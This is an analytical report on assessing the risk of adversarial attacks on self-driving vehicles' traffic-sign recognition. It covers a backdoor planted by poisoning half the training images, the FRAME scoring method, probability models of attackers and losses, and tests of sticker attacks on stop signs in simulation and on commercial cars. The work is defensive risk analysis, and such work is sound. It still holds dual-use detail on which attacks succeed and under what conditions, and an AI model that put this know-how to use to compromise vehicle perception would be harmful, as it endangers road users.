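Experiments can replace some of these judgements. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, measured a poisoning attack on a traffic-sign classifier to find out how much damage the attack could do and how little effort it would take. They followed ISO/IEC 27004:2016, a standard for measuring information security.

The researchers trained a small neural network on German traffic signs, then used existing software, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, to plant a backdoor by poisoning half of the training images. They gave the network no defences because they wanted to find the most damage the attack could do and the least effort it would need.

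| Measure | Original data | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of signs classified correctly | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Average precision: how often a predicted class is right | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Average recall: how many signs of a class the model finds | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| F1-score: precision and recall combined | 0.94 | 0.01 |

Schröder and Breier calculate a single figure for the damage by subtracting each poisoned value from 1 and adding the results. They report 4.62, but the table's values give 0.94 + 0.98 + 0.98 + 0.99 = 3.89, and the sum cannot exceed 4 because none of the four numbers can exceed 1. The corresponding figure for the original data should be 0.22 instead of the reported 0.1.

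The attack clearly did great damage on either set of figures. But a company that ran the same test with a defence in place, got 3.89 and compared it with 4.62 would wrongly conclude that the defence had helped. Comparing the accuracy figures directly would be better, especially since all four measures largely count the same mistakes.

It is also unclear what the accuracy of 0.06 describes. Schröder and Breier say only that they took the second set of measurements with the poisoned dataset. If the test signs carried the backdoor's trigger, 0.06 measures how well the attack works. If they were ordinary signs, the model would fail its first routine test and never be used in a taxi. Another team would have to settle this before repeating the experiment. They would also have to settle the number of sign classes, which is 70 in the description of the data and 43 in the network.

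### Why effort stays as separate values

Schröder and Breier recorded the attacker's effort as four values:

- 21 steps: ten for the required knowledge, six for the goal and five for choosing which labels to change
- 1,037 seconds to train the network with the attack
- 9% of the processor's capacity
- about 8,138 MB of graphics memory

Schröder and Breier did not combine these values because steps, seconds, percentages and megabytes have no common unit. The attack-potential points in ISO/SAE 21434 can be added up only because a table sets how many points a month or an expert counts for. Schröder and Breier had no such table, and no measurements of other attacks that might have shown whether 21 steps is a lot.

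Keeping the values separate also avoids some misleading comparisons. A faster graphics card would shorten the 1,037 seconds without making it easier to reach the manufacturer's data. The steps are also unequal. Choosing a backdoor counts as one step, and so does training a substitute classifier.

The experiment assumed access to half of a manufacturer's training images, so the measurements leave out what is probably the hardest part of the attack. Schröder and Breier nevertheless call the risk "critical", the top level of a three-level scale from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, because the damage was high and the effort low. They set no threshold for "low effort", so the rating still depends on judgement.

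### FRAME: published success rates in place of tests

Few companies could test every known attack on their own model. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) instead uses success rates from published research to help rank the attacks a machine-learning model might face. The process is largely automated, but the user chooses one kind of attacker and fills in a questionnaire on matters such as how easily that attacker could alter the training data and how severe a wrong output would be. Answering it requires technical knowledge of the system being assessed but no expertise in attacks on machine learning.

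FRAME turns the answers into numbers from 0 to 1 and then calculates a score for each attack:

1. **Feasibility.** It multiplies the values for all the conditions the attack needs, takes the logarithm, and rescales the results so that the easiest attack gets 1 and the hardest gets 0. It does this separately for digital and physical attacks.
2. **Success rate.** It looks up published attacks of the same kind on similar systems. If there is no exact match, it averages the results of looser matches and gives the closer ones more weight.
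3. **Likelihood.** It multiplies feasibility by success rate, then combines the digital and physical results: L = 1 − (1 − L_digital) × (1 − L_physical).
4. **Risk.** It multiplies likelihood by impact and by 10, with a maximum score of 10.

Suppose, for illustration, that the patch has a feasibility of 0.8, a physical success rate of 0.6 and an impact of 0.9, and that the attacker has no digital access. The score is then 10 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 4.32. If retraining halves the success rate, the score also halves, to 2.16, whereas the product of three metrics would not change.

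The printed formula for impact contains an error. It subtracts each severity from 1 and multiplies the results, so a severity of 0.9 gives an impact of 0.1. Shapira and colleagues say that impact should rise with severity, so they probably meant to subtract the product from 1. With the printed formula, the patch would score 0.48, and a more harmful attack would score lower.

FRAME rescales feasibility so that the easiest attack gets 1. If the company introduced a safeguard that made every attack half as feasible, the easiest attack would still get 1 and the scores would hardly change. FRAME is therefore better at ranking the attacks on one system than at showing whether that system has become safer overall.

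### Rescoring after a defence

Shapira and colleagues also show how to rescore a system after adversarial retraining, using a model that ranks product reviews for an online shop. Two attacks that make the model misrank a review originally had the highest scores, 5.984 and 5.593. At a 30% success rate after retraining, they scored 1.795 and 1.678. Attacks that slow the model down then ranked highest, at 2.849 and 2.737, because retraining does nothing against them. A company could use such results to decide what to work on next.

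However, the size of the drop is doubtful because FRAME multiplies the old score, which already includes a success rate, by the new success rate. This counts success twice and makes retraining look more effective than it is. For the patch, FRAME's shortcut gives 4.32 × 0.3 = 1.30, whereas putting the new rate into the full formula gives 2.16.

The published success rates are another source of error. Shapira and colleagues used a language model to extract them from papers. When they checked 50 records by hand, the average accuracy was 0.8. Researchers also usually test attacks on academic models, which may be easier to deceive than the ones in cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that some published attacks worked every time against certain commercial sign-recognition functions, but success rates overall were much lower than expected.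 One likely reason is that many commercial systems store the locations of signs they have detected. A taxi company should treat a success rate from the literature as provisional and replace it with its own test result.

### Nine out of ten from the experts

Shapira and colleagues evaluated FRAME on six systems in use at different organisations. The six were the review model and systems for email security, mobile network traffic, image quality, satellite communication and product search. The evaluation did not include a vehicle or an attack using an object stuck to a road sign.

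People who worked on each system filled in the questionnaire and then said whether they agreed with FRAME's top threats. Three experts in adversarial machine learning also discussed each case and rated the results together. On average, they rated the overall accuracy of the rankings 9 out of 10 and the individual scores of the top five attacks 9.2.

These are good marks, but the experts saw FRAME's answers before giving their own, and people often find a plausible list convincing. Asking the experts for their rankings first and then comparing them with FRAME's would have been a harder test. The evaluation also didn't include attacks on the six systems to check the predicted success rates, so the marks show that experts find the output sensible, not that the scores are correct.

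The experts suggested adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, because a monitoring system may notice an attacker who sends thousands. The number would matter for someone trying to copy the taxi's recogniser remotely, but not for someone with a patch.

### Measured robustness in later risk ratings

Assessors can rate the threat in words even when robustness tests are available. Pavlitska and colleagues list ISO/IEC TR 24029, a technical report on assessing the robustness of neural networks, among the relevant standards, but they use no test results in their rating of the sticker attack.

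Newer tests produce results that an assessor could use more directly. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tests whether perception of an altered stop sign is reliable within the necessary safety margin as the vehicle approaches. It tests the altered sign on its own, in severe sun glare, and in severe fog with low light. With the altered sign alone, the situation was unsafe because the results were erratic and confidence never became stably high. The result was also unsafe when glare was added. For the taxi, this test is more informative than the share of images that a patch spoils, because the recogniser can miss the sign in many images and still report it in time to stop.

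ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, put a measured value into the risk formula itself. They studied attacks on a vehicle's internal network, not on a learned perception model, in a lane-keeping benchmark. The standard's matrix gave five of the attacks the same risk value, 5, although monitoring software caught some far more often than others. ud din and Ahmed therefore extended the standard's example formula to

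R = 1 + I × F × E,

where I is impact, F is feasibility and E is the share of attacked samples that the best monitor fails to flag. The attack that was hardest to detect now had a value of 4.91, and the other four had values between 1.00 and 2.35.

A taxi company could use the patch's success rate in place of E. Severe impact and high feasibility each count as 2 in the formula, so the risk value would be 1 + 2 × 2 × 0.6 = 3.4 before retraining and 1 + 2 × 2 × 0.3 = 2.2 afterwards.

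Multiplying by a measured rate can also understate a danger. In the lane-keeping benchmark, the best monitors flagged one attack in more than 99% of samples, which lowered its risk value to 1.01, almost the minimum, even though the car ended up nearly 25 metres off course. The low value makes sense only if the vehicle reacts to the alarm in time, an assumption built into the formula.

The patch's risk value has a similar problem. If the patch worked on one approach in a hundred, its risk value would be 1.04, about the same as for a harmless attack. Yet if 100 taxis approach the sign, each with an independent 1% chance of failing to recognise it, the chance that at least one fails to recognise it and drives through is about 63%.

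## The case for probability models of attackers and losses

A success rate measures only how often the patch works. To predict the number of crashes and decide how much to spend on preventing them, the taxi company also has to estimate how often someone will try the attack, how many taxis will pass the sign, how often a missed sign leads to a crash and what a crash costs. A probability model combines these estimates and carries their uncertainty through to the result.

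Analysts can't add up verbal ratings or compare them with the cost of a defence. Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*, warn that risk matrices can lead organisations to spend money on the wrong defences. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for using value ranges and probability distributions instead.

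### Expected collisions at the junction

The simplest model multiplies four estimates:

expected collisions a year = attempts a year × taxi passes per attempt × misreadings per pass × collisions per misreading

With invented numbers, the patch gives

2 × 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.6.

Suppose the planner also has a map that lists the sign, and the map fails to correct only one misreading in a hundred. The rate of uncorrected misreadings falls to 0.003 per pass, and the expected number of collisions to 0.006. If a collision costs the company €500,000 and the map costs €60,000 a year (both figures are also invented), the map reduces expected losses by 0.594 × €500,000 = €297,000 a year, so it is worth buying.

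If the passes are independent, an expected 0.6 collisions means about a 45% chance of at least one collision in the year, not 60%, because some years have two or more. The formula assumes that each patch stays up for all 1,000 passes. If the company took a patch down after its first collision, the expected number would be about 0.52.

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a widely known information security method, divides risk in much the same way. Analysts estimate how often a threat event occurs, how likely it is to cause a loss and how large that loss would be. They give each factor a probability distribution instead of a single value, then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values thousands of times to estimate the range of possible losses. The Open Group's *Open FAIR* consists of two standards, one for the factors and one for the analysis process, and is meant to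 suit any risk scenario.

The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020) separates controls that make losses rarer from controls that make them smaller. The map makes collisions rarer, and approaching the junction more slowly could also make them less severe.

The multiplication is easy. Finding believable inputs is much harder, and researchers have developed different models for different inputs.

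### Defences that fail together

The map's failure rate is a conditional probability, the chance that the map fails when the recogniser has already misread the sign. A Bayesian network can represent such dependencies. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables whose arrows point to it.

In *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Bayesian Defense Graphs*, Behfarnia and Eslami (2019) used a network of this kind to estimate how likely a fake GPS signal is to get past a vehicle's countermeasures. In their "defence graph", basic checks feed into six anti-spoofing techniques, and the attack succeeds only if it gets past them all.

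They first needed the probability that each basic check detects a fake signal. For a check on the signal's time of arrival, they rated the expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment needed to defeat it at 2, 1, 3 and 1, each out of 3. The total is 7 out of 12, or 0.58, which they used as the probability of detection. A second version, which divided a CVSS score by ten, gave 0.57.

They then filled in the conditional tables using earlier research. The timing check combines the time-of-arrival check with a clock check, which has a CVSS-based detection probability of 0.34. If the two checks work independently, the calculation is as follows.

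| Time of arrival | Clock | Chance of this combination | Chance that the fake signal passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects | Detects | 0.57 × 0.34 = 0.194 | 0.005 |
| Detects | Misses | 0.57 × 0.66 = 0.376 | 0.05 |
| Misses | Detects | 0.43 × 0.34 = 0.146 | 0.10 |
| Misses | Misses | 0.43 × 0.66 = 0.284 | 0.995 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 0.32, so about a third of fake signals would pass the timing check. (Behfarnia and Eslami label the last column as successful detection, but the values make sense only if it means that the attack gets through.)

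The full network gives the likelihood that an attack succeeds against a chosen set of techniques. Multiplying this likelihood by the impact gives the risk. For GPS, the impact is 10 out of 12 points, or 0.833. Behfarnia and Eslami also recalculated the likelihoods for a system with errors, for example from noise or faulty hardware.

| Techniques in use | Likelihood of success | With 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
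| Authentication | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Authentication and timing check | 2.5% | 8.2% |
| Three techniques | 0.71% | 3.3% |
| Four techniques | 0.14% | 1.0% |
| Five techniques | 0.04% | 0.42% |
| Six techniques | 0.008% | 0.13% |

The smallest figures are the most sensitive to errors. Errors of 10% barely change the result for authentication alone but make the result for six techniques about 17 times higher. In the second row, with 10% errors, adding a timing check makes a successful attack more likely, although an extra reason to reject a signal should not help the attacker. The cause is probably the way the errors enter the tables.

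The larger weakness is in the first step, which turns difficulty scores into likelihoods. A check that scores 7 of 12 points for difficulty does not necessarily catch 58 of every 100 fake signals. The likelihoods also assume that someone has already launched an attack, so they leave out how often anyone tries.

The structure is still useful for the patch, because drawing an arrow from recogniser to map prompts an assessor to ask whether misreadings could also make the map wrong. Suppose the company updates its map with observations from the taxis' own recognisers. A patch that stays up for weeks could then remove the sign from the map as well. If the map failed in half of all misreadings instead of one in a hundred, the expected number of collisions would rise from 0.006 to 0.3.

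### Attacks that nobody notices

An attack that fools the recogniser does no harm if somebody spots it in time. Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, therefore estimate the chance that an attack both succeeds and escapes detection:

risk = P(damage) × size of damage

P(damage) = P(attack succeeds) × P(nobody detects it, given that it succeeds)

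The inputs are a sample of images, a set of attacks that the adversary could use, and a curve showing how likely a change of a given size is to go unnoticed. The assessor runs every attack on every image and keeps the smallest change that fools the model, since a careful adversary would prefer that one. The estimate is then

P(damage) ≈ (1/n) × [Ψ(d₁) + … + Ψ(dₙ)],

where n is the number of images, dᵢ is the smallest successful change to image i, and Ψ(d) is the chance that a change of size d goes unnoticed. An image that no attack can spoil adds zero. For example, if four of five sign images add 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 and the fifth adds nothing, the estimate is 2.1 / 5 = 0.42.

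The usual alternative is to count the attacks that succeed with changes smaller than a fixed limit, but the choice of limit can change which model ranks higher. Klemenc and Trittenbach tested four image classifiers on 200 small photographs. With a strict limit, attackers fooled a model called Engstrom-Robust on 16% of images and one called Rice-Overfit on 20%. With a looser limit, the figures were 48% and 42%, reversing the order. The new estimate, which needs no limit, gave 0.76 for an ordinary classifier and 0.44, 0.43 and 0.33 for three hardened ones.

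These four numbers can rank the models against each other, but they are not real probabilities of damage. Klemenc and Trittenbach had no human inspectors to supply the detection curve, so they built a substitute from the average sensitivity of the four models. With that substitute, the average score of any group of models is at or just below 0.5, however good or bad the models are, and here it is 0.49. A company that wants to know how much damage to expect has to measure detection.

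It would also need a different measure of size for the patch, because the experiment used the largest change to any single pixel, and by that measure even a small patch that passes for graffiti counts as a huge alteration. At the junction, detection matters mostly because it limits how long the patch stays in place. If an inspector removes the patch after 100 passes instead of 1,000, the expected number of collisions falls by 90%.

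### What the attacker would choose

The number of attempts a year is the hardest input to estimate because attackers respond to defences. Game theory can model these responses, but it commonly assumes that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs. Conventional risk analysis doesn't need that assumption, but *Insider threat modeling* (2019) points out that it can't represent an opponent who thinks strategically. Adversarial risk analysis is meant to model a strategic opponent without assuming this shared knowledge. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) distinguishes uncertainty about the outcome once both sides have acted, gaps in the analyst's knowledge, and uncertainty about how the opponent makes decisions.

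The defender treats the attacker as someone who picks the most rewarding option, but whose preferences are unknown. If an attack either succeeds or fails, its value to the attacker under defence d is

V(a, d) = P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure),

where P is the attacker's own estimate of the chance of success and U is how much the attacker values each outcome. The defender gives P and U probability distributions and then works through these steps:

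1. Draw one possible attacker, with particular values of P and U.
2. Find the option with the highest V, including the option of not attacking.
3. Repeat many times. The share of simulated attackers who choose an option is its probability under that defence.
4. Do the same for every other defence, then choose the one with the best expected result for the defender.

Rios Insua and colleagues applied this approach to a document-management firm with 90 computers. A competitor could try to win the firm's customers by flooding its website with traffic up to 30 times in a year. Each attempt costs the competitor €792 and has a 0.2% chance of being detected, which would cost the competitor about €2.4 million. The firm can buy different levels of protection, each absorbing a different amount of traffic.

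| Protection, in gigabits per second | Simulated competitors who attack | Number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 1,000 | 18 to 30 |
| 5 | All 1,000 | 12 to 30 |
| 10 | All 1,000 | 1 to 30 |
| 1,000 | None | 0 |

The largest system therefore deters the attack altogether, and the best package combines it with a firewall, a fire-protection system and comprehensive insurance. A model with a fixed attack rate would not have included this deterrent effect.

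The result for 10 gigabits shows how much depends on the attacker's assumed character. On the firm's own assumptions, only about 3% of attempts would overwhelm that system. An attempt would then bring the competitor about €1,200 on average and cost about €5,700, mostly through the risk of detection. A competitor interested only in average profit would normally stay away. The simulated ones attack mainly because Rios Insua and colleagues assume that they enjoy taking risks. (These sums convert lost market share into euros, a step missing from the printed formula.)

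U is even harder to choose for the patch, because someone who puts a patch on a stop sign may want publicity, revenge or to make a video, whereas a competitor wants customers. The calculation also takes effort. *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021) notes that simulation becomes demanding when the two sides make long sequences of decisions, and offers an automated method that uses Bayesian networks instead.

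### A rental fleet and altered road signs

*A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components* (Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2024) combines most of these ideas in a driving example. The owner of a fleet of self-driving rental vehicles wants to choose defences for the coming year. Each vehicle has three blocks: perception, location, and decision and control. Attacks enter through perception or location and may spread to decision and control.

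Each block has a probability q that its defences fail. For a learned model, q can come from robustness tests. In one illustration, a classifier under attack gets about 87% of images right without a defence and 93% with one, so q falls from 0.13 to 0.07. For each simulated year, the program draws the number of attacks, their entry points, the blocks that fail and the resulting losses.

The possible attackers include a terrorist group and a criminal gang, either of which could alter road signs to mislead perception. Either could instead attack one of two competing companies. Without extra defences, the terrorists believe on average that an attack on perception has a 75% chance of success, and they expect it to kill 25 people. A module that protects the learned models lowers these estimates to 15% and 5 deaths. The competitors' vehicles, with estimates of 50% and 22.5 deaths, then look like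 better targets. The owner's losses fall, but some of the danger moves to other vehicles on the same roads.

In 10,000 simulations by Camacho and colleagues, the owner had a one-in-twenty chance of losing more than €1.32 million in a year with only basic insurance. The best package, which added the protective module and a system for patching and monitoring software, cost €2,300 and cut that loss threshold to €59,520. Adding a firewall as well would have cost €3,450 by the published prices, so the program excluded the full set of defences for being €50 over the owner's €3,400 budget. An owner who saw that would probably raise the budget and run the comparison again.

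Altered signs account for less of this improvement than the example suggests. Camacho and colleagues assume 32 denial-of-service attacks a year, with an average direct financial loss of €21,000 each. If nine in ten succeed, these attacks alone cost about €600,000 a year. The terrorists and the gang together make only seven attempts a year, some of them against competitors.

The example also omits harm to people, which matters most at the junction, from the owner's losses. It counts deaths towards the terrorists' notoriety, at €6 million each, but limits the owner's losses to financial costs, equipment damage and downtime. A taxi company that copied this list of losses would choose its defences without accounting for harm to the people in the crash.

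### Tenfold errors

Each of the four numbers for the junction could easily be ten times too high or too low. Changing one at a time gives the following results.

| Input | Range | Expected collisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 0.2 to 20 | 0.06 to 6 |
| Passes per attempt | 100 to 10,000 | 0.06 to 6 |
| Misreadings per pass | 0.03 to 1 | 0.06 to 2 |
| Collisions per misreading | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.06 to 6 |
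| All four together | All lowest to all highest | 0.00006 to 2,000 |

The misreading rate is capped at 1 because a taxi can misread the sign at most once per pass. The last row ranges from one collision in about 17,000 years to more than five a day. Both extremes are very unlikely, since all four errors would have to push the result in the same direction, but the estimate of 0.6 should still be quoted with a range.

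Uncertainty about the number of attempts can also raise the expected number of collisions. Suppose 0.2, 2 and 20 attempts a year are equally likely. The average is 7.4, which gives 2.2 expected collisions. An assessor who enters only the middle estimate of 2 attempts will get 0.6 and understate the risk.

A single tenfold error can change the decision about the map. If attempts are ten times rarer than estimated, the map saves €29,700 a year, about half its cost. The comparison between two defences is less sensitive to such errors. A map that removes 99% of misreadings prevents almost twice as many collisions as retraining that removes half of them, whatever the number of attempts, passes or collisions per misreading. The company could therefore be confident that the map is more effective, even if it didn't know whether either defence was worth its cost.

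### When the inputs are guesses

The main objection to these models is that their inputs are also expert judgements. Camacho and colleagues took their inputs from public sources and from two experts on their own team, one in cybersecurity and one in financial planning. Too few attacks on vehicles have been recorded for anyone to check whether terrorists would make four attempts a year or none. A manager may mistake a figure like 0.3 for a measurement, as with DREAD scores.

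Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) share part of this concern in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They warn that extra detail can give "a false sense of accuracy" when data are sparse, because the results then depend on many poorly supported assumptions. Their paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts about risks from advanced AI systems rather than vehicles, but the modelling problems are similar.

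A probability model lets others see the guesses behind its results. For example, Camacho and colleagues say they based their figure of 32 denial-of-service attacks on how many organisations in the US transport sector reported such attacks in 2022. That is a count of victims across an industry, not of attacks on one fleet, and much of the result depends on it. A reader can replace the number and run the simulation again. If the same experts had written "high likelihood" instead, readers would probably have missed the mistake.

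A model also shows which guesses are most worth improving. In the junction formula, a tenfold error in any input changes the answer about tenfold, so the company should start with the inputs it can easily improve. It can count passes from trip records and measure misreadings on a test track. If these measurements confirm its guesses, tenfold errors in the other two inputs still leave a range of 0.006 to 60 collisions a year. That range is very wide, but the uncertainty now comes only from how often people attack and how often a misreading ends in a crash.

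This reply works only if analysts test the inputs that matter. Camacho and colleagues report one sensitivity test in detail, which varies the owner's aversion to risk and leaves the best package unchanged. Testing the attack rates would have been more informative.

Jackson and colleagues call FAIR the most mature earlier attempt to quantify cyber risk in the way insurers do, but they see several limits in it and in similar methods:

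- **Stable human attackers.** The designers of these methods had people in mind, with fairly steady abilities. If a new AI tool lets a beginner design a working patch in an afternoon, last year's estimate of attempts is out of date.
- **Independent inputs.** Some FAIR-style models treat their factors as unrelated or only weakly related. At the junction, a busy road could bring more passes and also more collisions per misreading. Modelling every link is hard, since five inputs have 10 possible pairs and ten inputs have 45.
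- **Missing causes.** FAIR's factors don't trace how a particular ability leads to a particular attack. Bayesian networks can do that, but their tables grow quickly, and standard ones can't represent a loop in which attackers and defenders keep reacting to each other.
- **Little to check against.** Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods. Sensitivity tests on an AI risk model show whether its answer is stable, not whether it is true.

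Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions. Two models may give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the defences in the same order, which is often sufficient for a decision. They also recommend recording the evidence and confidence behind each assumption, and updating the models when that evidence changes as well as on fixed dates.

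## Does fooling a model endanger the vehicle?

A patch that makes a sign recogniser miss a stop sign defeats one component. Whether the vehicle then drives into the junction depends on everything between the recogniser and the brakes, and researchers have long disagreed about how much a successful attack on one model proves. In 2017, Lu and colleagues argued that there was no need to worry about adversarial examples in self-driving cars' object detectors. Two groups demonstrated physical attacks on such detectors the following year, and dozens more papers followed. Most of these papers measured the model's errors and not the car's behaviour, so Grosse and Alahi call for more realistic evaluations.

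### From the sign to the model, and from the model to the brakes

*On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes two gaps that an attack has to cross before it can endanger a vehicle.

The "system-to-AI" gap is the difference between what an attacker can change in the world, for example by putting up stickers or shining lights, and the pixels the model receives. An attacker who knows which pixel values would fool the model still has to find a printed pattern that produces those values through the vehicle's camera while the vehicle is moving.

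The "AI-to-system" gap lies between the model's error and the vehicle's behaviour. A detector may miss a stop sign that is still too far away to matter, or miss it in a few frames while the tracking software, which links detections across frames, retains it. In both cases, the car still stops despite the error.

When later software such as a tracker usually corrects the error, it lowers the feasibility rating, as a map does, because the attacker has one more obstacle to overcome. The impact rating should fall only if the outcome itself changes, for example if the taxi brakes late and hits the other car at walking pace.

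### How often researchers test the whole vehicle

Shen and colleagues counted 63 attacks and defences in 53 papers. Only 16 (25.4%) were tested on a whole driving system, either in simulation or on a real vehicle. Among attacks on camera object detection, which include patch attacks, only 7.4% were tested this way. Similar surveys found that all the attack papers on drones and 94% of those on speech recognition tested the complete system. Cost explains part of the difference, since a self-driving test car costs about $250,000 and the attacks being tested are intended to make it crash.

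*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* narrowed 9,748 search results to 21 papers. That ratio exaggerates the shortage of relevant studies, because the search terms caught almost any paper about attacks on autonomous machines. In the more informative last step, the reviewers read 50 promising papers in full and rejected 29, many because the researchers had only run the attack on a dataset or had not reported what the vehicle did.

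Eighteen of the remaining studies concerned cars and three concerned drones, and only one reported a crash involving pedestrians. The attackers usually had full knowledge of the model but needed to know almost nothing about the rest of the vehicle. The reviewers point out that such attacks are less realistic unless the model leaks or the attacker has a close substitute, and the attacker at the junction has only a substitute.

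Because whole-vehicle tests are so scarce, many published success rates describe only the first part of the attack path.

### Stop signs in simulation

Shen and colleagues tested three published attacks on stop signs with a simulated car. They varied the car's speed, the lighting and the weather, and averaged the results over ten runs. They could not fully reproduce one of the attacks, so they used the published rates to simulate the detection failures it causes.

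Two of the attacks never made the car run the stop sign. The third, ShapeShifter, succeeded only at the lowest speed. The table shows ShapeShifter's results in clear weather at noon, without a map that lists the sign. The two distances follow from the system's settings. The tracker deletes a sign after two seconds without a detection, and the car brakes at 3.4 m/s².

| Speed | Frames within 10 m in which the detector missed the sign | Distance covered in two seconds | Braking distance | Car ran the sign |
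|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 km/h | 91.3% | 9 m | 3 m | Always |
| 24 km/h | 99.8% | 13 m | 7 m | Never |
| 32 km/h | 100% | 18 m | 12 m | Never |
| 40 km/h | 100% | 22 m | 18 m | Never |
| 48 km/h | 100% | 27 m | 26 m | Never |

The attack defeated the car at only one speed, and its success rate against the detector was lowest at that speed. To keep the car from starting to brake, the attacker has to hide the sign for the two seconds before the braking point. At 16 km/h, this covers roughly the last 12 metres. At 48 km/h, the attack has to start working 53 metres away, where the sign is small in the image and the detector's errors are harder to control.

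The result also depended on how the system used its map. ShapeShifter still made the car run the sign at 16 km/h when the system used the map only to look up the distance to the junction. The car always stopped when the map listed the sign and the system combined that entry with the camera's detections. This supports the earlier decision to lower the rating only when the map lists the sign and the planner obeys the map.

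For a taxi without such a map, these results support lowering the patch's feasibility rating at normal approach speeds only if the taxi's tracker works in a similar way. They do not support lowering it for slow approaches, such as in a queue of traffic moving towards the junction. The impact rating should not be lowered because the taxi is slow, since the crossing vehicle may be travelling much faster.

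### Does the simulator match the road?

To check the simulator, Shen and colleagues put a printed ShapeShifter sign on a closed road and drove past it 20 times at 16 km/h, filming with a phone on the windscreen. They compared the detector's confidence in each drive with its confidence in the simulation. The correlation averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80, which they consider sufficient for this kind of test.

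The result is encouraging, but the comparison covered only one attack at one speed, and no driving software controlled the real car. A correlation of 0.75 means that the simulation accounts for a little over half of the variation in the detector's confidence on the road (0.75² = 0.56). It shows that confidence rises and falls at similar points in both settings, but does not show that it reaches the same level. The simulated stops at 24 to 48 km/h therefore still need confirmation on a test track.

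### Thirty attacks on commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, by Wang, Xie and colleagues, tested real cars. The team borrowed or rented four cars from popular brands, all 2023 or 2024 models. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, giving five combinations of car and sign. The researchers reproduced three published sticker attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and designed each on two substitute models. This made 30 tests, each repeated three times.

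Only 2 of the 30 attacks (6.67%) worked, whereas the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when attackers transferred their patches to another model. Both successes were among the 12 stop-sign attacks, which are the most relevant to the running case. They were against the same car and worked every time. One of them used RP2, for which the original paper had reported a success rate of only 18.9%.

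Two known patches defeated a stop-sign function from one manufacturer three times out of three, while a function from the other manufacturer resisted all six. A taxi company cannot tell from the average rate which of these functions its own recogniser resembles.

The tests also had limits. With only three runs, a patch that works on 60% of approaches would still fail all three about 6% of the time. The team drove at 8 km/h on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The cars displayed recognised signs to a human driver, so a successful attack left the display blank but did not show that a driverless car would fail to brake.

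Even so, the two successes show that patches designed on a substitute model can defeat a product on sale, a question the attack-potential rating left open. A company that has not tested its own recogniser can therefore realistically assume that public methods are enough to fool it. Without a map, the feasibility rating should stay high until the company has done that testing.

### When the car remembers the sign

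Three of the four cars stored a sign's location once they detected it. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. The three cars still responded as if the sign were there. This "spatial memorisation" makes hiding a sign harder, because the attacker has to prevent every detection on the approach, but it makes creating a false sign easier, because one detection is enough.

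Wang and colleagues express this with a formula. Suppose a car could detect the sign over a distance d, travels at speed v and needs time t to store a detection. The approach then contains m = d / (v × t) opportunities to store the sign. If fᵢ is the attack's success rate during opportunity i, the chances of success over the whole approach are

hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

creating a sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ).

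Suppose a patch hides the sign in 80% of frames, the detection distance is 30 metres and the storage time is one second. At 40 km/h the vehicle has 2.7 opportunities to detect the sign, so the patch succeeds on about 55% of approaches. At 8 km/h it has 13.5, and the patch succeeds on about 5%. The car-park tests may therefore have made the attacks look weaker than they would be at road speed.

A slow approach hinders the attacker here, but it helps the attacker in Shen and colleagues' simulated car, whose tracker deletes a sign after a fixed time. The taxi company has to know which kind of memory its software uses before it chooses test speeds.

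Applied to outdoor measurements, the formula greatly reduces the published success rates.

| Attack | Average share of frames with the sign hidden | Estimated success over the approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, full knowledge of the model | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, full knowledge of the model | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, full knowledge of the model | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| Average of all three, transferred to other models | 39.1% | 12.6% |

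When the SIB attack creates a false stop sign instead, its estimated success rate on other models is 64.2%. A false sign would normally do less harm than a hidden one, but it could make a taxi brake in front of a following car, so it deserves a separate entry in the threat list.

Memorisation probably does not explain all of the failed attacks in the car park. The car without it resisted every attack on its stop-sign function, and the only car that the researchers fooled had it. Wang and colleagues call memorisation one potential major factor, which seems about right.

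The formula also treats a late detection as a failure for the attacker. RP2 hid the sign in almost every frame from 20 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres. Detection at that closer range is early enough for a dashboard display to show the sign, but a driverless taxi travelling at 48 km/h needs about 13 metres to stop, even when braking hard at 7 m/s². The estimate of 6.6% could therefore be much too low for a driverless vehicle.

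The two teams also found that distance had opposite effects on RP2's success against the same detector, YOLOv2. Shen and colleagues' version worked best close to the sign. At 48 km/h, it hid the sign in 70% of frames within 10 metres but only 46% within 30 metres. Yet both teams had matched the original paper's overall success rate to within about three percentage points. An overall rate can therefore obscure how success varies with distance, which determines whether a car stops, so the taxi company should record its results by distance.

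### Attacks designed for the whole vehicle

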